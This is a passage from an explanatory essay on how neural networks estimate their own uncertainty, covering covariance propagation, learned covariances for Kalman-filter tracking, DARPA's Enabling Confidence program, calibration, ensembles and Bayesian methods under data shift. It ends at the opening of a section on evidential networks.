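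### Errors that vary together

Correct variances are not enough if the errors are related. The average of two estimates with a variance of 4 each has a variance of 2 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is

(4 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 4) ÷ 4 = 3.6

The second estimate adds very little. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of estimates. With 100 estimates, all correlated at 0.8, assuming independence gives a variance of 0.04, while the true variance is about 3.2. This matters for video because consecutive frames usually share the same fog, the same obstruction and the same gaps in the network's training.

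Correlation between errors can also carry useful information. A single camera usually measures direction more accurately than distance, so its position errors stretch along the line of sight. If that line runs northeast, the east and north errors tend to rise and fall together. With a variance of 4 for each and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 7.2 along the line of sight but only 0.8 across it. A filter that receives only the two variances, without the covariance, treats the variance as 4 in every direction, so it gives the camera's measurement too much weight along the line of sight and too little across it.

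### Carrying noise through the network

Linearisation is the simplest way to get an output covariance. It treats the network as a straight line near the input it has received:

output covariance ≈ J × input covariance × Jᵀ

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. With one input and one output, the formula reduces to the slope squared times the input variance, so a slope of 3 turns an input variance of 4 into an output variance of 36.

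Linearisation works when the noise is small enough for the slope to stay about the same. Many networks contain a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose its input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (2021) gives formulas for the output's true mean and variance, which in this case are 0.399 and 0.341. Linearisation gives a mean of 0 and a variance of either 0 or 1, depending on which slope the software uses at zero.

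The error can be much larger. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs the sine of its input. If the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, linearisation gives an output variance of 4, but the true variance is about 0.5 because a sine stays between −1 and 1. The paper also shows how the unscented transform, a common alternative, can fail. This method runs a few carefully placed inputs through the network and calculates the covariance from the results. If all of those inputs fall where the sine wave crosses zero, the calculated variance is zero.

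Moment matching works through the network one layer at a time. A layer first multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, and the covariance of the result is exactly W × input covariance × Wᵀ. The layer then applies a function such as the ReLU to each result. The method assumes that the function's inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and computes the mean and covariance of the outputs. It then treats those outputs as Gaussian and moves to the next layer.

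The covariances between neurons are the hard part. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series for them:

covariance of outputs i and j = Σₖ (ρᵏ ÷ k!) × Dₖ(i) × Dₖ(j)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two inputs, and k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dₖ is the kth derivative of the average output with respect to the average input, multiplied by the kth power of the input's standard deviation. For two ReLUs with standard normal inputs correlated at 0.8, the first term is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the second is 0.051. The later terms bring the covariance to 0.254. Dividing by each output's variance, 0.341, gives a correlation of about 0.75, so the ReLUs slightly weaken the correlation between the errors.

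Some earlier methods ignored correlations between inputs. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) replaced the covariance matrix with its diagonal, which is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Kuang and Lin illustrate the problem with a network that copies one input to many neurons and averages the copies. The output is identical to the input, so if the input variance is 1, the output variance should also be 1. With 100 neurons, a method that keeps only variances gives 0.01.

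Wright and colleagues checked their results by adding random noise to images of handwritten digits and running 75,000 noisy versions of each through a small network. The variances they measured were on average 0.1% to 0.9% larger than the calculated ones. For an earlier approximation, the gap was 38% to 73%.

Two papers from 2026 replaced the series with exact formulas. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, and Kuang and Lin cover several functions and deeper networks. The result for a deep network is still approximate, because the method treats each hidden layer's output as Gaussian when it is not. Kuang and Lin built an example in which a hidden value is always 0 or 2, with equal probability. Its mean and variance are both 1, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that exceeds 3 about 2% of the time. The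 next neuron switches on only when the value exceeds 3, which never happens, but the method still calculates a positive variance for that neuron.

Large inputs are a further obstacle, since an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Kuang and Lin did not test large problems, and their formulas do not apply to attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind most current language models.

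Sampling avoids most of these restrictions. An engineer adds random noise to the input, runs the network many times and calculates the covariance of the outputs. This works for any architecture, but it is slow. For roughly Gaussian outputs, 200 runs estimate the variance with a typical error of about 10%, and reducing that to 1% takes 20,000. At 30 frames a second, 200 runs per frame means 6,000 runs a second, which is a lot for a computer on a small drone.

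Linearisation, moment matching and sampling all calculate how much the answer changes when the input is noisy, but a Kalman filter needs an estimate of how far the answer is from the truth. If a faulty network always outputs a distance of 10 km, even an exact calculation gives a variance of zero, although the aircraft could be anywhere. Simpson's target recogniser may have had a milder form of the same fault. If noise in the overhead images rarely changed its answers, propagating that noise would have made the wrong answers look reliable. DARPA's first research question, about reflecting input noise in the output, therefore covers only part of what a filter requires.

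### Training a network to output a covariance

A network can instead learn the size of its errors from examples where the right answer is known. Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained networks to output a covariance matrix alongside each estimate. For a position in three dimensions, this takes six extra numbers, three for the variances and three for the correlations.

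Training minimises a penalty that depends on both the error and the reported covariance. For a single quantity it is

penalty = error² ÷ (2 × variance) + ½ × ln(variance)

If the squared error is 9, reporting a variance of 1 gives a penalty of 4.5, a variance of 9 gives 1.6, and a variance of 100 gives 2.35. The first term penalizes overconfidence and the second penalizes excessive caution, so over many similar cases the best variance to report is the average squared error. The full version uses a matrix instead of a single variance, so the network can also learn how errors vary together.

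Russell and Reale tested this on simulated videos of an object moving through space. A network estimated the object's position in each frame, and a Kalman filter combined the positions into an estimate of its velocity. With one fixed covariance for every frame, the median velocity error was 0.75 mm per second. Learned variances reduced it to 0.61, and learned covariances to 0.32. The position estimates were the same in all three cases, so the improvement came from the uncertainty estimates, mostly from including the correlations between errors.

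Russell and Reale then randomly altered the colours of the images, a change the network had not seen in training. The mean error with learned covariances rose from 1.36 to 1.87 mm per second, not much better than the 2.14 with a fixed covariance. The network had learned how large its errors were on familiar images, but this did not carry over to the altered ones. Adding an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, obtained by running the network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off, reduced the mean error to 1.56. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network, which processes the frames in sequence, to do the filtering as well. It matched the best filter on familiar images, with an error of 1.37, but reached 2.05 on the altered ones.

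Russell and Reale's second test used real video from a car to estimate how far the car had moved and turned between frames. Errors in neighbouring frames were strongly correlated, but a standard Kalman filter assumes they are uncorrelated. Compared with a fixed covariance, learned covariances reduced the turning error but raised the position error from 0.147 m to 0.162 m. Russell and Reale then trained the network through the filter, adjusting the reported covariance to minimise the filter's final error. This reduced the position error to 0.138 m, partly because the network learned to overstate its uncertainty where errors persisted from frame to frame. The overstated covariances help that filter, but another program that took them literally would overestimate the error in each measurement.

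This work contradicts DARPA's 2022 announcement, which claimed that "even the most advanced techniques only estimate output variances – not covariances". Russell and Reale had produced full covariance matrices three years earlier, with funding from DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office, which later ran Enabling Confidence. *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also produced them, by sampling at each activation function.

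A narrower claim would have been fair, because many popular methods kept only variances, and those that carried covariances through a network relied on approximations or computationally intensive sampling. DARPA also warned in its advance notice, published in May 2022 as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA to release Enabling Confidence AIE opp*, that simple covariance measures often fail to describe output uncertainty accurately. In the May version of its first research question, DARPA asked for an output covariance matrix, and in the June version it asked more broadly for "statistical models".

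### What the project has shown in public

Jacobs's slides describe one example, by the contractor STR (Systems & Technology Research). A radar produces a map with distance on one axis and speed towards or away from the radar on the other. A neural network estimates the distance and speed of each object on the map, and a separate component estimates the covariance of those figures. A conventional statistical estimator then combines the measurements into tracks, each with its own covariance. In the earlier example of the radar and the camera, the covariance component would be meant to replace the reported variance of 1 with something close to 9.

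The slides use colour, on a scale from low to high fidelity, to show how closely the estimated uncertainty matched the truth for different objects. They give no error rates or comparison with a tracker that used a fixed covariance, so they illustrate the design but don't show how well it works.

In October 2022, Rees reported in *Aurora Develops Scalable Methods to Enhance ML Systems* that Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, had also won an award. Aurora planned to work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a system that detects objects in images and gives an uncertainty for each detection.

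No final evaluation of Enabling Confidence appears to be public, so it is unknown whether any team achieved the tenfold speedup or reduced the error of a conventional estimator. No published paper seems to acknowledge funding from the project. Wright and colleagues' paper answers much of DARPA's first question, but it acknowledges other Defense Department funding. STR has continued to work for DARPA on related problems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) reported an $11.4 million extension of STR's air combat work, in which sensor fusion is one of the challenges.

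### Learned covariances in recent trackers

Other researchers have since tested whether better uncertainty estimates make a conventional tracker more accurate, which was DARPA's second question. *CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) tracked pedestrians with several cameras. Its small network takes ten features of each detection, including the estimated depth and the detector's confidence, and outputs a covariance for the person's position on the ground. The experiment kept the detections identical and changed only the covariances, so any difference in tracking came from the covariances.

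"Enabling Confidence" compares the network with a rule engineers had tuned by hand. The table gives results for WildTrack, one of the paper's two datasets, and for one of its three trackers. The tracking score measures how consistently the system follows the same person, and higher is better. The error ratio is the average squared error relative to what the covariance implies, so a figure below 1 means the covariance was too large. The last column gives the share of errors inside an ellipse that should contain 86.5% of them.

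| Conditions | Covariance | Tracking score | Error ratio (ideal 1) | Errors inside ellipse (ideal 86.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Hand-tuned | 95.5 | 0.45 | 94.4% |
| Clear | Learned | 89.6 | 1.13 | 90.0% |
| Degraded | Hand-tuned | 75.8 | 0.86 | 89.8% |
| Degraded | Learned | 77.6 | 1.58 | 85.0% |

In clear conditions, the learned covariance was much better calibrated, but the hand-tuned one tracked better. The hand-tuned rule overstated the errors by a factor of about two, a mistake that the radar example suggests does fairly little harm. In degraded conditions, the learned covariance tracked slightly better even though its error ratio was further from 1. A project that judged covariances only by calibration could therefore pick the worse tracker.

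The clear-weather gap may be partly due to the short test, which covered only 40 frames. When Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison with all three trackers on five stretches of WildTrack, the learned covariance was 0.4 points behind on a related score in clear conditions, well within the variation between stretches. In degraded conditions it was 2.6 points ahead on the tracking score used in the table. On their second, more crowded dataset, it had no consistent advantage over the hand-tuned rule. A covariance cannot recover a person the cameras missed or tell apart two people standing close together.

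They also tried the obvious shortcut of dividing each covariance by the detector's confidence score. In degraded conditions on WildTrack, this gave an error ratio of 2.7. A detector may give a very high confidence score to a pedestrian's presence and still misplace them by a metre.

Roberts and colleagues created the degraded conditions by adding bad weather with an image generator. They retrained the detectors for each condition, so they never tested the system on weather that was new to all its parts. In a harder test, they left one condition out when training the covariance network. On WildTrack, the hand-tuned rule then did better on two of the three tracking measures.

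Other recent systems adjust the covariances inside the filter. *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) uses a network to rescale the covariances according to the innovation, the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) learns corrections to baseline covariances and begins training as an ordinary filter, so it departs from the standard method only where the data support it. *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) trains one network to estimate the noise of a vehicle's motion sensors and another for the noise of its position measurements. *Coordinate ascent neural Kalman-MLE for state estimation* (2025) learns the noise covariances together with the models of how the object moves and how the sensor measures it.

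The innovation would have revealed the error in the radar example, where the average squared difference was 13 instead of the expected 5. It would not have shown which sensor was at fault. If the system attributed the extra 8 to the radar, it would give the network even more weight, and the true variance would rise from 5.92 to 7.69. The innovation also doesn't reveal errors that the sensors share. If fog made the camera and another sensor overestimate the distance by the same amount, the difference between their readings would look normal.

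### Moving human oversight to a higher level

Jacobs's slides suggest that statistical confidence "could move human oversight of tactical defense systems to a higher level". The slides give automated support for battlefield defence as an example but do not explain what the higher level would be. Presumably a person would set the rules or supervise many engagements at once instead of approving each one.

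The estimates would then matter far more. Suppose hostile and non-hostile aircraft produce average readings of 0 and 6, and the system puts the dividing line at 3. If the errors are Gaussian with a variance of 1, the system mistakes one kind for the other about once in 740 cases, which a commander might accept. If the true variance is 9, it does so about once in six. Reporting the correct variance would show that the system should pass these cases to a person, but it would not make the aircraft easier to tell apart. A commander who had expected to supervise from a higher level would be back to reviewing cases one by one.

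Even a correct variance can hide rare, large errors. Suppose 99% of a sensor's errors have a variance of 1 and the other 1% have a variance of 100. The overall variance is 1.99. Gaussian errors with that variance would exceed 6 in either direction less than once in 40,000 readings, but this sensor's errors do so about once in 180. Russell and Reale warn that their own method, which assumes Gaussian errors, may severely underestimate the chance of a large one. An occasional bad reading is tolerable in a tracker, because more readings follow, but not in a weapon that fires on it.

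Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A hundred consecutive frames of the same aircraft in the same fog may provide little more evidence than one trial. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of use, including an enemy's attempts at deception, and the public record of Enabling Confidence contains no such test.

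## Ensembles, Bayesian networks and recalibration tested on shifted data

Enabling Confidence produced little public evidence of how its uncertainty estimates behave in unfamiliar conditions. The evidence is much better for image classifiers, which choose a label instead of estimating a distance. It starts with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which showed that the best classifiers of the time were far more confident than accurate on ordinary test images. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work.

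### Why more accurate networks were worse calibrated

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues later compared an older five-layer network design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older one.

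The likely cause is the way training scores a network. The penalty for each picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. Once the network labels almost every training picture correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for nearly the whole training set, and its confidence on new pictures rises too, whether or not its accuracy does. In one training run, the penalty on the test pictures was rising while the share of them the network got wrong fell from 29% to 27%, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have kept training.

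Overconfidence was also associated with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and with a weaker penalty on large weights, both common practices at the time. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that either caused it.

### Temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

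probability of label i = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all labels

Suppose the scores are 6 for "tank", 3 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". Their exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063. A very high temperature makes all labels almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero gives the top label a probability of almost 1. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

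To choose T, an engineer takes labelled pictures that were not used in training and finds the value that gives the lowest average penalty on them. This takes a fraction of a second, and the network itself needs no retraining. Guo and colleagues measured the expected calibration error before and after:

| Data | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
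| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (documents) | Averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters (news articles) | Averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did not help. One of them fits a full matrix to the scores, about 10,000 numbers for 100 labels. It overfit the small calibration set and raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.5%, which was higher than with no correction.

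Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used to fit the temperature come from the same source as the pictures the network will later classify. That assumption fails for Simpson's target recogniser, which was trained on angled views and gave wrong answers on overhead pictures. If it was right 90% of the time on angled views like those in its training data, its confidence of 0.9 was already calibrated there. The fitted temperature would have been 1, which leaves confidence unchanged, so the recogniser would have given the same wrong answers on the overhead pictures with the same confidence.

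### Doubt about the model itself

Training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. These settings tend to give similar predictions on familiar images, because the training data constrains them there, and may give different predictions on unfamiliar ones. A method that uses several settings can therefore capture some epistemic uncertainty, which temperature scaling cannot do.

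Bayesian statistics has a standard way to do this. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data, and updates it:

posterior(weights) ∝ probability of the data given the weights × prior(weights)

The prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by the posterior. If only two settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and they gave "tank" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

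Nobody can compute this sum for a real network. If each of a million weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of a million settings, a number with about 300,000 digits. Weights are continuous, so the sum is an integral over a million dimensions, and it has no formula. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the workarounds into sampling, which draws settings from the posterior, and optimisation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution.

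Variational inference is the main method of the second sort. It gives each weight a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and together these define a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring this distribution close to the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) sets this out for a small network. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights from the distribution, runs the network with each, and averages the results. The usual version assumes that the weights vary independently and that one bell-shaped region adequately approximates the whole posterior.

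The Laplace approximation makes a similar assumption but starts from a trained network. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the method as placing a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, with its width set by the curvature of the posterior there. If a small change in a weight makes the fit to the data much worse, the variance of that weight is small. A full description of the curvature for a million weights has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify it. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) applied the method only to the last layer in one experiment and ignored all interactions between weights in another.

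Monte Carlo dropout needs even less extra work. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on the same input and using the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. They proved that a network trained this way is equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model, provided that dropout comes before every layer of weights. The proof does not establish that the approximation is close. The reported uncertainty also depends on how many parts the engineer chooses to switch off.

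Deep ensembles are the crudest of these methods. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed them as a source of uncertainty estimates in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), though researchers had long used groups of networks to improve accuracy. An engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. The method has no explicit prior or posterior. It relies on the different starting weights producing networks that fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs, though training does not force them to disagree.

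*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, lists exploring only one region of good weights as a weakness of both variational inference and dropout. The members of an ensemble can end up in several regions, but ensembles take more computation to train and more memory to store, as the table shows for k samples or k networks.

| Method | Networks to train | Storage | Runs per image |
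|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 network | 1 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1 | 1 network and the last layer's covariance | 1, plus k repeats of the last layer |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 network | k |
| Variational inference | 1 | Twice 1 network | k |
| Deep ensemble | k | k networks | k |

### Telling disagreement from ambiguity

When several networks look at the same picture, their answers contain more information than the average does. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p it is the sum of −p × log₂(p), in units called bits, so a certain answer has an entropy of 0 and a fifty-fifty choice between two labels has an entropy of 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

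total entropy = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement

Suppose one network gives "tank" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, with "truck" as the only alternative. The average probability of "tank" is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits are disagreement between the networks. If both networks give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero.

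| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0 |

Researchers usually treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the rest as aleatoric, although some doubt that the two separate this cleanly. If the usual view is right, more training pictures of the vehicle might resolve the first case, while the second would require a better sensor.

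The third row is the dangerous one. Two networks trained on the same angled views of a single missile may well make the same mistake about an overhead view, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Ovadia's comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of existing methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. It covered image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories) and on ImageNet, as well as a text classifier, a predictor of clicks on advertisements and a classifier of bacterial DNA.

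For the photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, giving 80 altered versions of each test set. They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tried applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer, which takes less computation. Full dropout and variational inference used 128 runs per picture, while the ensemble used ten. For a camera delivering 30 frames a second, that means 300 runs a second with the ensemble and 3,840 with dropout.

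The next table gives the expected calibration error on the altered photographs. In the columns headed "bad case", a quarter of the 80 altered sets did worse than the figure shown. The last column gives the version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all labels and so ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, bad case | ImageNet, bad case | ImageNet Brier, bad case |
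|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.914 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.899 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.123 | 0.896 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.922 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.835 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images and under mild corruption, but its calibration error grew quickly as the corruption got worse. Good calibration on familiar data therefore did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Ensembles were the most robust to shift, but their calibration error in the bad case on CIFAR-10 was still 0.11, and every method became less reliable as the shift increased.

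On ImageNet, dropout had a lower calibration error than the ordinary network but a slightly worse Brier score, so better calibration does not guarantee better probability estimates overall.

Disagreement among members is a more likely explanation for the ensembles' better results than the extra capacity of ten networks. When members choose different labels for a blurred picture, the averaged prediction is less confident than the members are on average. Ovadia and colleagues tested the capacity explanation by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and the larger networks did no better under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members.

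The ranking of methods varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal test images but the best Brier score on heavily rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it working at all on ImageNet, so a method that does well on a small benchmark may be impractical on a large one.

The advertising data were shifted by replacing some of the information about each advertisement with random values. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, but their median calibration error of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097. Dropout did better, at 0.085. Temperature scaling, which is meant to improve calibration, raised the error to 0.113.

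The DNA test came closest to what Simpson described. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria, then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Every unfamiliar bacterium counted as an error, so the figure depends on how many of them the test included. Still, averaging ten networks did not prevent wrong answers with high confidence.

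### A closer approximation that did worse

Dropout and variational inference only roughly approximate the Bayesian average, so a better approximation might do better under shift. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior, and records that position at intervals. Given unlimited time, the recorded positions are true samples from the posterior.

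Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors, and their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They intended the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not for practical use.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same answer as the reference, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
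| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (reference) | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between separate runs) |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |

The Bayesian reference was the most accurate method on clean images, but on corrupted images it fell to the level of a single ordinary network, well below the ensemble. The last column shows that ensembles came closer to the reference's answers than variational inference did, although many people regarded ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative.

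A second paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained the failure. On heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and an ordinary network 69%. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the training data contain no information about what the weight should be. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and each sampled network has a random value for that weight.

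This does no harm as long as the corners stay black. But suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and the prior variance of each weight is 0.2. The random weights then add an error to the input of every neuron in the first layer, with a variance of 100 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 5 and a typical size of about 2.2. Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel these errors, because the later layers are not linear. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the corners whatever they contain.

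The same thing happens not just with corner pixels but with any combination of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data, for example when two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Noise breaks many such regularities at once, while rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them, which matches the pattern of failures. When fog or extra brightness was added, one version of the Bayesian network classified digits no better than chance, while an ensemble still got more than 90% of them right.

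Ensembles avoid this problem because each member is an ordinary network whose unused weights are close to zero. Dropout networks avoid it for much the same reason. Both therefore perform well under shift partly because they are far from the Bayesian ideal.

Izmailov and colleagues also designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks roughly competitive with ensembles, though on one kind of corruption they still did worse than a single ordinary network. Others have questioned whether the reference was accurate. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the accuracy of the separate runs differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, which suggests that the runs were exploring different parts of the posterior.

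The result counts less against Bayesian methods than it seems to. Setting unused weights to zero amounts to assuming that anything new in a picture is irrelevant. That assumption is reasonable for sensor noise but not for an unfamiliar launcher, whose new features an operator needs to know about. In the first of the two papers, the Bayesian reference was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising when an image was unfamiliar. It gave a randomly chosen photograph of a house number lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

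### Large pretrained models

All these experiments used networks that are small and old by current standards. Engineers now usually take a large model pretrained on a huge collection of images and adapt it to their task. Some of the older findings still hold for these larger models.

The finding that accurate networks are overconfident has not held up, at least on ImageNet. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs and found all of them underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 0.016.

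Corruption improved these models' calibration largely by coincidence. They started out underconfident, and their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so the gap closed. Recalibration removes the initial underconfidence, which had provided a margin of safety. It does this by fitting a temperature below 1, which raises every confidence, and under heavy corruption the raised confidences are too high. For the EVA model, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. Ovadia's warning about temperature scaling therefore still holds, even though the models are now underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar data.

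Blur and noise added by software are a poor substitute for the changes that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks where the change was mostly real, such as a different hospital scanner or a wildlife camera in a new place. Models adapted from pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembling also helped on both, and ensembles of adapted models gave the best results overall. Recalibrating each member before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average.

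For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration set. This probably works by lowering confidence overall, which would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data. Elaborate methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simple ones.

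Results are worse on satellite images, which are more relevant to military use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models on satellite images with clouds added. At the third level of cloud, temperature scaling slightly raised the average calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. Ensembles helped only partly. Passing the least confident answers to a person did not solve the problem either, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

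These results may look worse than Roschewitz's because *Beyond Accuracy* left the pretrained part of each model unchanged and trained only a small component on top. The members of such an ensemble presumably share any faults in the pretrained part. Nobody has tested whether adapting the whole model would help with clouds.

Detectors, which find objects as well as label them, differ widely in how their uncertainty responds to shifted data. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested dropout and a related method, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers, on detectors trained on photographs. On pictures of tattoos, Faster R-CNN lost about 76% of its detection score, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx lost 69% of its score, but its entropy barely changed. An operator monitoring RT-DETRx's uncertainty would have had almost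 no warning, and switching between the two sampling methods would have made no real difference.

Ensembles still have the best record, but they require a lot of computation when the models are large. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) trained the same pretrained-and-adapted network three times on ImageNet, and the ensemble's accuracy was 82.2%, against 80.7% for one network. *Evidential Transformation Network* also used three members, fewer than the five that Ovadia and colleagues found sufficient. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, omits ensembles because each added member requires more computation. Computation also limits the use of ensembles on small drones, even with much smaller networks, which is one reason researchers have tried to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single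 run of a single network.

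## Evidential networks: can one network report its own ignorance?

A small drone may have only enough computing power to run one network once for each camera frame. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives speed as the main advantage of methods that need a single run, especially in safety-critical systems that must respond in real time. Evidential networks output an amount of evidence with each answer, and distance-aware networks measure how far an input lies from the training data. Both are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty without training or running several networks.

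### Counting evidence

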